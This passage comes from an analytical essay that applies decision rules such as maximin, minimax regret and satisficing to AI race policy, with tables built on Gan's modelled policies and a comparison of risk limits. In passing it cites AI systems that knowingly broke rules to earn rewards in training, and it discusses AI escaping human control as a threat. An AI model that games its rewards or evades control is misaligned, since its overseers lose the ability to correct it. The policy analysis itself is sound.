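The rules often agree in practice. McPhail and colleagues compared measures of robustness on three water problems: the supply for southern Adelaide, the operation of Lake Como, and flood protection on a fictional river based on part of the Rhine. For each two measures, they counted how many pairs of options both put in the same order. The same count for Gan's ten policies gives similar results:

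| Rules compared | Gan's ten policies | Water problems |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights and minimax regret | 89% | 89–100% |
| Maximin and equal weights | 69% | 41–100% |
| Maximin and minimax regret | 62% | 46–98% |

Maximin ranks the options differently from the other criteria in both cases, partly for the same reason. Many of the options for Adelaide had zero reliability in their worst scenario, so maximin could not separate them. This is likely to happen in any AI race so dangerous that most policies leave catastrophe almost certain. If an analyst added an even worse race in which every policy left a 99% risk, maximin would rank all ten equally.

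Two rules can also rank most pairs of policies the same way and still produce different winners. Equal weights and regret agree on 40 of Gan's 45 pairs, but the five they rank differently include the pause and the 5% floors, which are the top two policies under both rules.

McPhail and colleagues advise choosing a measure to suit the decision. A threshold makes sense when there is a strict requirement, such as a city not running out of water. Regret makes sense when planners also worry about spending too much on something they turn out not to need. They suggest paying more attention to extreme scenarios when failure would be severe, though whether to go as far as maximin is a separate question.

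The climate study shows how much the choice of decision rule can matter when mistakes in one direction are much worse than mistakes in the other. Rennels and colleagues tested 100 policies, one designed for each model, in all 100 models. The policy with the smallest maximum regret reaches net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050. A policy that weights the models equally gets there nearly 30 years later.

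The difference comes mainly from models in which warming does lasting damage to economic growth. On average, emitting about 500 billion tons too much carbon causes four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as high. Choosing the policy with the lowest average regret instead of the lowest maximum gives almost the same path until 2050, so the result doesn't depend only on the worst case.

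In Gan's table, the pause loses up to 27 points if the race is the both-finish one, and the 0.85% floors lose up to 38 points if it isn't. Because both policies risk large losses, the regret rule favors something in between, so it does not always favor caution.

### What a new option is worth

The 24-month mutual pause described earlier leaves a 7% risk in the first-finish race and 79% in the other. Adding it to the ten policies changes the results for three of them as follows:

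| Policy | Average | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24-month mutual pause | 43 | 79 | 12 |
| 12-month pause by the leader | 61.5 | 94 | 27 |
| 5% floors | 63.5 | 86 | 34 |

Equal weights and minimax regret both favor the mutual pause. Maximin still favors the 0.85% floors, because their worst case of 67 is better than the pause's 79. The value of making the pause possible, for instance through verification research, therefore depends on the rule. Having the option lowers the best available average by 18.5 points and the smallest maximum regret from 19 to 12, but it doesn't improve the maximin result.

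Adding the mutual pause also reverses the regret ranking of the other two policies. The regret of the 5% floors rises from 19 to 34, while that of the leader's pause stays at 27, so the leader's pause now ranks higher. If the talks then failed and the government removed the mutual pause from the list, the floors would rank higher again.

A mutual pause requires the rival to agree and comply, so the leader can't choose it alone. The leader can offer one and fall back on its own pause if the rival refuses. With a one-in-five chance that the rival accepts and keeps its word, the average falls from 61.5 to 57.8. This calculation leaves out the drawbacks of negotiating and the risk that the rival accepts and then cheats.

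Having more options can also lead the rules to favor similar policies. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compared several approaches to managing a simulated lake that collapses, perhaps permanently, if pollution passes an unknown level. It tested three versions of robustness: giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, satisficing over many futures, and keeping options open. All three favored similar strategies. The paper also found that robust strategies may be better than optimal ones when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from.

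Gan's results contain one such policy for AI, though it isn't among the ten. If the leader pauses for 12 months and the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the risk in the both-finish race is 47%. In the first-finish race the risk would be 29% or less, because better safety in the follower's program can only reduce the danger in this model. A pause with shared safety research would therefore do at least as well as each of the ten policies in the first-finish race and better than all of them in the both-finish race. It would rank first under equal weights, maximin and minimax regret, even with the mutual pause on the list, and it would be the only policy to pass a 50% threshold in both races.

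This holds only if the follower adopts the safety methods and doesn't respond to them by moving faster.

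## Should the worst case decide when catastrophe is possible?

Maximin ranks policies only by their worst possible results. That is too cautious for most decisions, but it seems right in a case the philosopher Stephen Gardiner describes in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). The choice is between two options with unknown odds. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people would probably choose B, as maximin requires, because an extra $50 is hardly worth the risk of being shot.

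Gardiner thinks that people should avoid the worst case when four conditions hold. The first three come from John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to choose principles for a just society:

- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes.
- People care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.
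- The threat is realistic.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues, in reply to Gardiner, that no single principle can cover all sensible precautions. It holds that the varied practices of navigators match our intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives maximin a more limited defense in *Maximin* (2020). He calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first two, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already favors removing the worst case, either because that case is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a tiny chance matters. In the third, very bad outcomes are more likely than moderately bad ones, and in the fourth, nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein hesitates to apply maximin in the last two if caution would cost a great deal or give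 up a very large gain.

### Does an AI race meet the conditions?

Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely, and there is no track record that could show which are right. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, cite a study of experts and forecasters in which the 75th-percentile estimate of AI's extreme risks was about 100 times the 25th. Gan's main scenario has a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, but Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave misaligned AI a 25% chance of taking over by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%.

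Someone who thinks the chance lies between 5% and 75% is still not completely ignorant, because they have ruled out a negligible chance. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls this "bounded uncertainty" and considers it much more common in regulation than complete ignorance. A lower bound can be enough for a decision. If caution is justified at 5%, a government doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 10% or 60%. So an AI race only partly meets the condition about probabilities, but what we do know strengthens the case for caution.

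Losing control of a superintelligence could kill everyone, but some people doubt that the threat is realistic. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something that we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat that is hard to conceive of, as viruses were before modern medicine, isn't necessarily improbable. They also point to AI systems that have knowingly broken rules to earn rewards in training. This evidence makes the threat credible, though it doesn't establish how likely the threat is.

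The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Sunstein warns that removing AI's worst cases would also give up extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. A supporter of caution could reply that a delay only postpones most of these gains, while extinction is permanent. Holding back is also easier to reverse, because a country can still go ahead a year later but can't unlearn how to build a dangerous technology.

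That reply is convincing for a country without a close rival. In a race, waiting may also have irreversible effects, because a rival that takes the lead might keep it. Caution then risks domination by that rival, and nobody would say they care little about that.

### Do remote possibilities get too much say?

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagines someone in New York who can take a dull, badly paid job there or a much better one in Chicago. The better job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Maximin therefore favors the dull job, however safe flying is, and by the same reasoning nobody should ever cross a street.

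Sunstein answers this kind of objection by saying that maximin is for people who have no probabilities, whereas Harsanyi's traveler knows that crashes are rare. Sunstein concedes that the objection has some force when people know that a danger is small but not exactly how small. For AI, even the lower survey figures are far higher than the risk of a plane crash, so loss of control is not a remote possibility in Harsanyi's sense.

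A different objection is that Gardiner's conditions make the argument trivial. Nobody needs a principle to justify paying $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe. The hard cases are the expensive ones, where maximin can use up resources that people need elsewhere. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser harms, some 90% likely. If it spends whatever it takes on the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the likely harms. This is a fair worry, because AI risk competes with pandemics and nuclear war for money and attention, although most of the policies in earlier sections cost little by comparison.

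Sunstein ultimately asks how much worse one policy's worst case is than another's, and what people lose by avoiding the worse one. A government can often answer both questions roughly without using probabilities.

### Two catastrophes

Winter and Bullock complain that the precautionary principle offers little guidance about what to regulate. In an AI race, it is also unclear which choice is cautious, because moving fast risks losing control of AI and moving slowly risks domination by a rival. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

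Others present racing as a safety measure. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could give up part of that lead to make AI safe. Rendall and colleagues doubt this, because it assumes that China would not start a preventive war first and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

The model of Roussel and colleagues can show how the cautious choice depends on which catastrophe a government has in mind. Suppose two states are equal, technological uncertainty is low and the rival races. By the model's formulas, the rival has an 82% chance of beating a state that pauses and a 50% chance of beating one that races. With the same 15% chance as before that a racing winner loses control, the risks are:

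| Choice when the rival races | Someone loses control | Someone loses control or the rival wins |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 12% | 82% |
| Race | 15% | 58% |

Two governments could agree on every number in the table, make opposite choices, and both describe their choice as precaution. A government that fears only loss of control should pause, while one that thinks defeat would be just as bad should race.

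Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that American leaders could foresee many of the forces behind the September 11 attacks, the Arab uprisings and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms these could take. They want Washington to prepare better for AI, with practical steps that would both reduce risks and "turbocharge U.S. competitiveness." This is good advice about preparation, since officials can rehearse for both a Chinese breakthrough and an escaped AI. It helps less in deciding how fast to develop AI, because a country can't speed up and slow down at once.

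### When every policy can end in catastrophe

A rival that races and loses control can still ruin a state that pauses. If the only outcomes are survival and ruin, pausing and racing have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. This is a general problem for policies that one country adopts alone.

One fix is to compare the *chance* of ruin in each policy's worst race, as the rankings of Gan's policies did. In the table above, pausing does better, with a 12% chance that someone loses control against 15%. This requires probabilities, which maximin was supposed to avoid, but sometimes the ranking doesn't depend on their exact values. Here pausing has the lower risk whether a racing winner's chance of losing control is 1% or 90%, because the rival doesn't always win.

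Another repair is to break the tie by comparing the next-worst results, a rule called *leximin*. If the rival pauses too, a state that pauses is safe from ruin and a state that races is not, so leximin also favors pausing. But leximin, like equal weights, depends on how an analyst divides up the races. Suppose policy A scores 0 and 5 in two races, and policy B scores 3 and 0. Both have a worst score of 0, so leximin picks A for its better next-worst score. If the analyst splits the first race into two identical ones, A scores 0, 0 and 5 while B scores 3, 3 and 0. Now B has the better next-worst score, so leximin picks B, even though the policies haven't changed.

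A government could also give the worst case extra weight without letting it decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports views of this kind and argues that a wish to avoid risk justifies them better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. If forecasters someday agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was 10%, a government that wanted to avoid risk would still have a reason for special caution, but one that only disliked unknown probabilities would not.

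### How the size of the loss changes the choice

The worst case can also dominate expected value, as the economist Martin Weitzman concluded in 2009 in work on climate change. Tan cites this work for the claim that deep uncertainty about catastrophe justifies aggressive precaution, because standard expected utility calculations break down.

The breakdown comes from *fat tails*, in which the chance of a loss falls slowly as the loss grows. Suppose a loss of 1 has a 10% chance, a loss of 10 has a 1% chance, a loss of 100 has a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each possible loss adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit. If the chance instead fell a hundredfold at each step, the total would never exceed about 0.11.

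In the first case, an analyst has to stop the list somewhere to get a usable answer, and the answer depends on where it stops. For AI, the natural place to stop is human extinction, but people disagree enormously about how bad that would be, especially about whether to count future generations. The economist William Nordhaus also objected that Weitzman's result needs special assumptions about the tail and about how people value extreme losses.

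An invented example shows what this disagreement can do to a decision. If AI turns out to be easy to control, full speed costs nothing, and slowing down costs 20 in delayed benefits and lost ground. If AI is hard to control, full speed has a 10% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down reduces that to 5% but still costs 20. The government thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is hard to control. For expected value it uses that estimate, while for maximin and regret it compares the average loss within each case:

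| Loss from a catastrophe | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Full speed | Full speed | Full speed |
| 600 | Slow down | Full speed | Full speed |
| 2,000 | Slow down | Slow down | Full speed |
| 10,000 | Slow down | Slow down | Slow down |

At a loss of 2,000, for example, the average loss if AI is hard to control is 200 at full speed and 120 with a slowdown, so full speed has a regret of 80. A slowdown has a regret of 20 if AI is easy to control, so minimax regret favors slowing down. Expected value still favors full speed, with an average loss of 20 against 30, because the government thinks AI is probably easy to control. The worst-case rule switches to a slowdown at a loss of 400, minimax regret at 800 and expected value at 4,000.

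Even a very large potential loss doesn't always favor slowing down. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which a slowdown lets a reckless rival overtake and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10%. Maximin and minimax regret now favor full speed however large the loss is. At a loss of 10,000, expected value favors slowing down only if the government thinks that AI being hard to control is more likely than the reckless rival by over four percentage points. As the loss grows, the ordinary cost of 20 matters less, and the choice depends almost entirely on which policy makes catastrophe more likely.

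### Guarantees for the worst case

Some economists have looked for rules that guarantee the best possible result in the worst case. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, a company privately learns whether its technology is harmful and wants to develop it further than the regulator does. A tax alone can lead to disaster, because the company grows slightly more optimistic as long as nothing goes wrong and keeps developing the technology past the point where the regulator would have stopped. A hard limit on development prevents this.

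*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends the idea to a company that learns both by advancing the technology and by waiting. The best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit: the regulator caps how far the technology may advance in each period and revises the cap as it learns more. If the company knows nothing beyond what the regulator knows, the regulator does as well as it would by setting the pace itself. A company that privately learns something worrying may go slower than the limit, which can only help. The adaptive limit is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

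The guarantee holds whatever the company might learn, and for many ways in which its interests might differ from society's. But it still depends on the regulator's initial probability that the technology is harmful. The model also has only one developer, so the only downside of waiting is that the benefits arrive later. With competitors, a limit that is ideal in this model could let a careless rival take the lead.

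Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* deals with a different unknown, how productive safety research is. A regulator wants to promise both a monthly risk ceiling and a deadline under which no level of AI arrives more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the research has to halve the danger almost six times. With all compute on safety, and productivity at the level Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the research takes about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. If productivity is less than 57% of the fitted level, no rule can keep both promises.

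Gan proposes that the lab learn first by spending 12 months on safety research alone, then follow the full-speed path a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The plan fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted level. At exactly that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first 30 months.

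If the monthly risk were at the limit for all thirty months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The plan's total risk is lower because its monthly risk stays well below the limit until near the end.

Even this guarantee requires the regulator to rule out some bad cases. The regulator cannot safely promise any strict ceiling if safety research might be useless, and if it is useless, compute floors raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points. The regulator therefore needs evidence about how well safety research works, much as Gardiner needs a way to tell realistic threats from imaginary ones.

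If the risk of permanently losing control at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, the same plan would cut it to about 0.3% by Gan's formulas, and customers would still give up 13% of five years of AI services. That looks like a good trade, and a government wouldn't need maximin to accept it.

The 8% in that bargain leaves out the danger from the rival's own program, because Gan represents the rival only by the 12-month deadline. The total risk would probably be well above 8%, since the learn-first plan finishes in month 30, almost as late as the compute floors that left 31 points of risk from a racing follower.

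## Who decides which outcomes are acceptable?

Gan's learn-first plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe from the leader's own program. That is acceptable under a 10% limit but not a 5% limit. Nothing in the model favors either limit, so anyone who uses satisficing has to get the limit from outside the model.

### When is "good enough" a rule of its own?

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1953) wanted to describe how people with limited ability to calculate make decisions. One example is a homeowner selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The owner would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but may have to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next.

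In that situation, using a threshold can be a simple way to maximize. Suppose offers are spread evenly between $10,000 and $20,000, and waiting for another one costs $1,250. An owner who has a $15,000 offer would gain $1,250 on average from one more offer, which equals the cost of waiting. The best plan is therefore to take the first offer of $15,000 or more.

A government choosing among AI policies can usually compare them all at once, so this reasoning doesn't carry over directly. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call the rule for such cases *robust satisficing*, and counting the races in which each policy passes is a version of it. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this rule with the philosopher Michael Slote's view that a person may settle for a good enough option even when a better one requires no extra sacrifice. They avoid that conclusion by suggesting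 that passing could be necessary for an option to be acceptable, but not sufficient. A government could then discard every policy that misses the limit and choose among the rest on other grounds.

Robust satisficing still maximizes the number of races a policy passes. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0 and every race has equal weight, the policy with the most passes also has the highest average score. People who adopt the rule because they distrust probabilities may therefore be assigning equal probabilities to the races without noticing. Mogensen and Thorstad find this objection hard to answer when an analyst counts races, because exactly one of the races is real. They think it may be weaker when the analyst counts probability estimates, since perhaps no single estimate is correct.

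Unlike ordinary maximizing, the rule ignores how far above or below the limit a policy falls. This is hard to justify for a limit on the chance of catastrophe, because a 36% risk is barely different from a 35% risk.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main argument for satisficing comes from voting theory. In an AI version of their example, six of ten forecasters favor a 12-month pause and four favor full speed. If each votes for one policy, the pause wins. But if someone adds an 11-month pause, the six may split three and three, and full speed wins with four. If the forecasters instead approve every policy they find good enough, both pauses can get all six votes.

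This protection against vote-splitting requires a limit that stays the same when the options change. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject limits based on regret, which are common in research on robust decision making. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that made Earth uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it. Similarly, in Gan's table, the compute floors with 0.85% for research have zero regret but leave a 67% risk if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

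### Whose outcome counts?

Simon extended the idea to groups by giving each member a separate threshold and calling an outcome satisfactory only if it meets all of them. For an AI race, the group could include a company, its customers, a government, its citizens, a rival country and people not yet born.

"The US keeps its lead" and "nobody suffers a catastrophe" pass different policies. No policy in Gan's table rules out catastrophe, so suppose the second threshold means a risk of at most 50%, which is already very lax. These are some of the results if the danger ends when the first country finishes. The third column gives the shortest time, at any point in the race, that the follower would need to catch up with a halted leader:

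| Policy of the leader | Keeps the lead? | Shortest catch-up time | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Yes | 9.9 months | 80% |
| Safety floor | Yes | 9.9 months | 57% |
| Compute floors, 5% for research | Yes | 4.5 months | 41% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Yes | 1.5 months | 97% |
| 12-month pause with safety work | Yes | 0 months | 29% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | No | 0 months | 71% |

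An official who cared only about the lead would accept the risk ceiling, which has a 97% chance of catastrophe, and reject the pause that serves customers, which has a 71% chance. Someone who cared only about catastrophe would accept the pause with safety work and the 5% floors. If keeping the lead means always leading by at least three months, the 5% floors are the only one of Gan's ten policies that meets both thresholds, but none of the ten meets both if the danger lasts until both countries finish.

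Adding people makes the test harder to pass. China's government would presumably reject a permanent American lead, so if each country set a threshold, only outcomes in which neither dominates would pass. Customers might set a limit on the services they lose. Under the learn-first plan they lose 13% of five years of services, but in Gan's calculations a version with only 7.5 months of learning would reduce the loss to 4.1% if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario. Whether the plan can meet a 5% limit therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured.

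### Limits that already exist

The AI Futures Project's example cap of 1% existential risk per company per month compounds to about 11% per company over a year (1 − 0.99¹²). Three companies at the cap would together have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year and 42% within 18 months.

The 1% cap comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that American regulation could cut the total risk to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The cap is an estimate of what one country could achieve in a race, and the Project calls it enormously high in one sense. For comparison, the Project cites the Federal Aviation Administration's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure condition.

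Nuclear power provides another comparison. According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, recommended that nuclear power expose a person to no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

| Limit | What it covers | Highest chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
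| US aviation | A catastrophic failure condition in one aircraft | 1 in 114,000, if the aircraft never landed |
| Starr's proposal for nuclear power | The death of any one person | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI Futures Project's example | An existential catastrophe from one company | 1 in 9 |

If the catastrophe killed everyone, a single company at the cap would expose each person to more than 1,100 times the risk Starr would have allowed.

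The companies' own limits mostly depend instead on what a model can do. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's framework as of September 2025, for example, required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, along with a written case that the model's misalignment risk was not "unacceptable" (*All the lab's AI safety plans*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace such qualitative thresholds with numbers tied to risk.

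AI companies have a practical reason to base risk thresholds on capabilities, which they can test. Makers of medical devices can estimate how often a device malfunctions, how often a malfunction harms a patient and how many patients use the device. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the US Food and Drug Administration combines those estimates. Nobody has the records to make comparable estimates for an AI that escapes human control.

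The law also doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't limit the probability of such an incident. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major jurisdiction has decided how often high-risk AI systems may fail.

### What would the public accept?

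Polls show what people fear from AI better than which outcomes they would accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two-thirds of American adults worry that advanced AI is likely to do significant harm to humanity if companies develop it without proper safeguards. In a May and June 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, reported in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

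The title claims more than the numbers support. A voter can care about extinction and still put the cost of living and health care first, especially if they don't know of anything a politician could do about AI. Neither result shows whether people would accept a 1% risk in return for faster medical progress, or a 5% risk to stay ahead of China.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) instead starts from what Americans already give up to avoid danger. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the country gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per capita. If the danger is spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the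 spending works.

In most versions of Jones's model, the country should spend at least 1% of GDP a year even if it gives no weight to future generations, and more if it does. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than 3,000 times the annual budget the Institute for Progress proposed for the government's AI testing center.

This approach puts a price on risk, so it needs no threshold. A government would keep reducing the risk until the next reduction cost more than it was worth. But the price makes sense only for small risks. At the same rate, avoiding the 11% annual risk from one company at the AI Futures Project's cap would be worth over $1.1 million per person, which most people could not pay.

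### What a strict limit costs

A stricter limit can also prevent an agreement. In Gan's agreement game, when the follower is 12 months from catching up, keeping an attempted breakout's chance of success at or below *b* reduces each country's payoff by 27 × ln(1/*b*)/12. Neither country will agree if that reduction exceeds the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Highest acceptable chance of success | Cost to each country | Would they pay? |
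|---|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter cheating) | 0.86 | Yes |
| 60% | 1.15 | Yes |
| 51.3% | 1.50 | Just |
| 50% | 1.56 | No |
| 25% | 3.12 | No |
| 10% | 5.18 | No |

A 10% limit costs more than three times what the agreement is worth to either country. Without cheaper monitoring, it would be worthwhile for them only if the follower needed 41 months to catch up. Even the 60% limit would end the agreement at about month 10 instead of month 18.9.

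These limits apply only once somebody attempts a breakout. If a government sees a 10% chance that its rival will cheat despite the deterrent, it faces a 6.8% chance of a successful breakout with the cheapest monitoring and a 5.1% chance with the most monitoring that both countries will buy. An official would accept either arrangement under a 10% limit on the overall risk of a successful breakout, but would reject both if the 10% limit applied to each attempt's chance of success.

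In this game, even a successful breakout from a pause is less likely to end in catastrophe than a race between both countries. Citizens who mainly want to survive are therefore better off with a poorly monitored pause than with none. Their government may still reject the agreement because it fears domination more.

Simon observed that people who cannot find a satisfactory option may lower their aspirations or widen their search. Here, lowering aspirations would mean accepting a breakout chance of at least 51%, while widening the search would mean paying for research on cheaper monitoring before deciding what to accept.

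### Setting limits and loosening them

Starr thought that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with estimating the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have gone beyond that role by choosing limits that elected representatives and regulators should choose after public debate. They regard existential risk from AI as speculative, but their argument about who should decide is just as strong if the risk is real.

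The AI Futures Project's proposal partly follows Starr's division of labor, because the government would set the cap and the outside assessors would only estimate the risk. But if one assessor put a company's monthly risk at 0.2% and another at 5%, whether the company passed would depend on how their estimates were weighted. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors for lower estimates.

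A public decision would be harder for AI than it was for aviation. *Bounding the Black Box* points out that AI has no accident record to derive a limit from and, in many uses, no agreement about what is tolerable. It calls for public deliberation first, and then for standards bodies to turn the agreed failure rates into technical requirements. A national process would still leave out people in other countries, who would also suffer in a global catastrophe.

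Competition makes any limit harder to keep. Khlaaf and Myers West object to using an arms race with China to justify weaker standards, mainly for military AI. They note that Starr worked on the Manhattan Project and proposed strict limits for nuclear power during an actual arms race. The precedent is encouraging but imperfect, because the United States could have slowed its civilian reactor program without losing its nuclear deterrent.

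Companies can also withdraw limits they set for themselves. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Anthropic for retreating from its pause commitments in the third version of its safety policy and asks the company to restore them.

The AI Futures Project would let the government relax its risk cap if China sped up. This could be right, since a strict cap can backfire when a rival is racing. But a faster Chinese program gives Americans no reason to find a catastrophe more acceptable. A legislature could separate the question of how much risk is acceptable from the question of how strict the cap should be. It would set a limit on the total risk from every country's AI and let regulators adjust the cap on American companies to stay within it. If no cap could keep the total below the limit, the regulators would have to tell the legislature, which could publicly raise the limit or seek an agreement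 with China.
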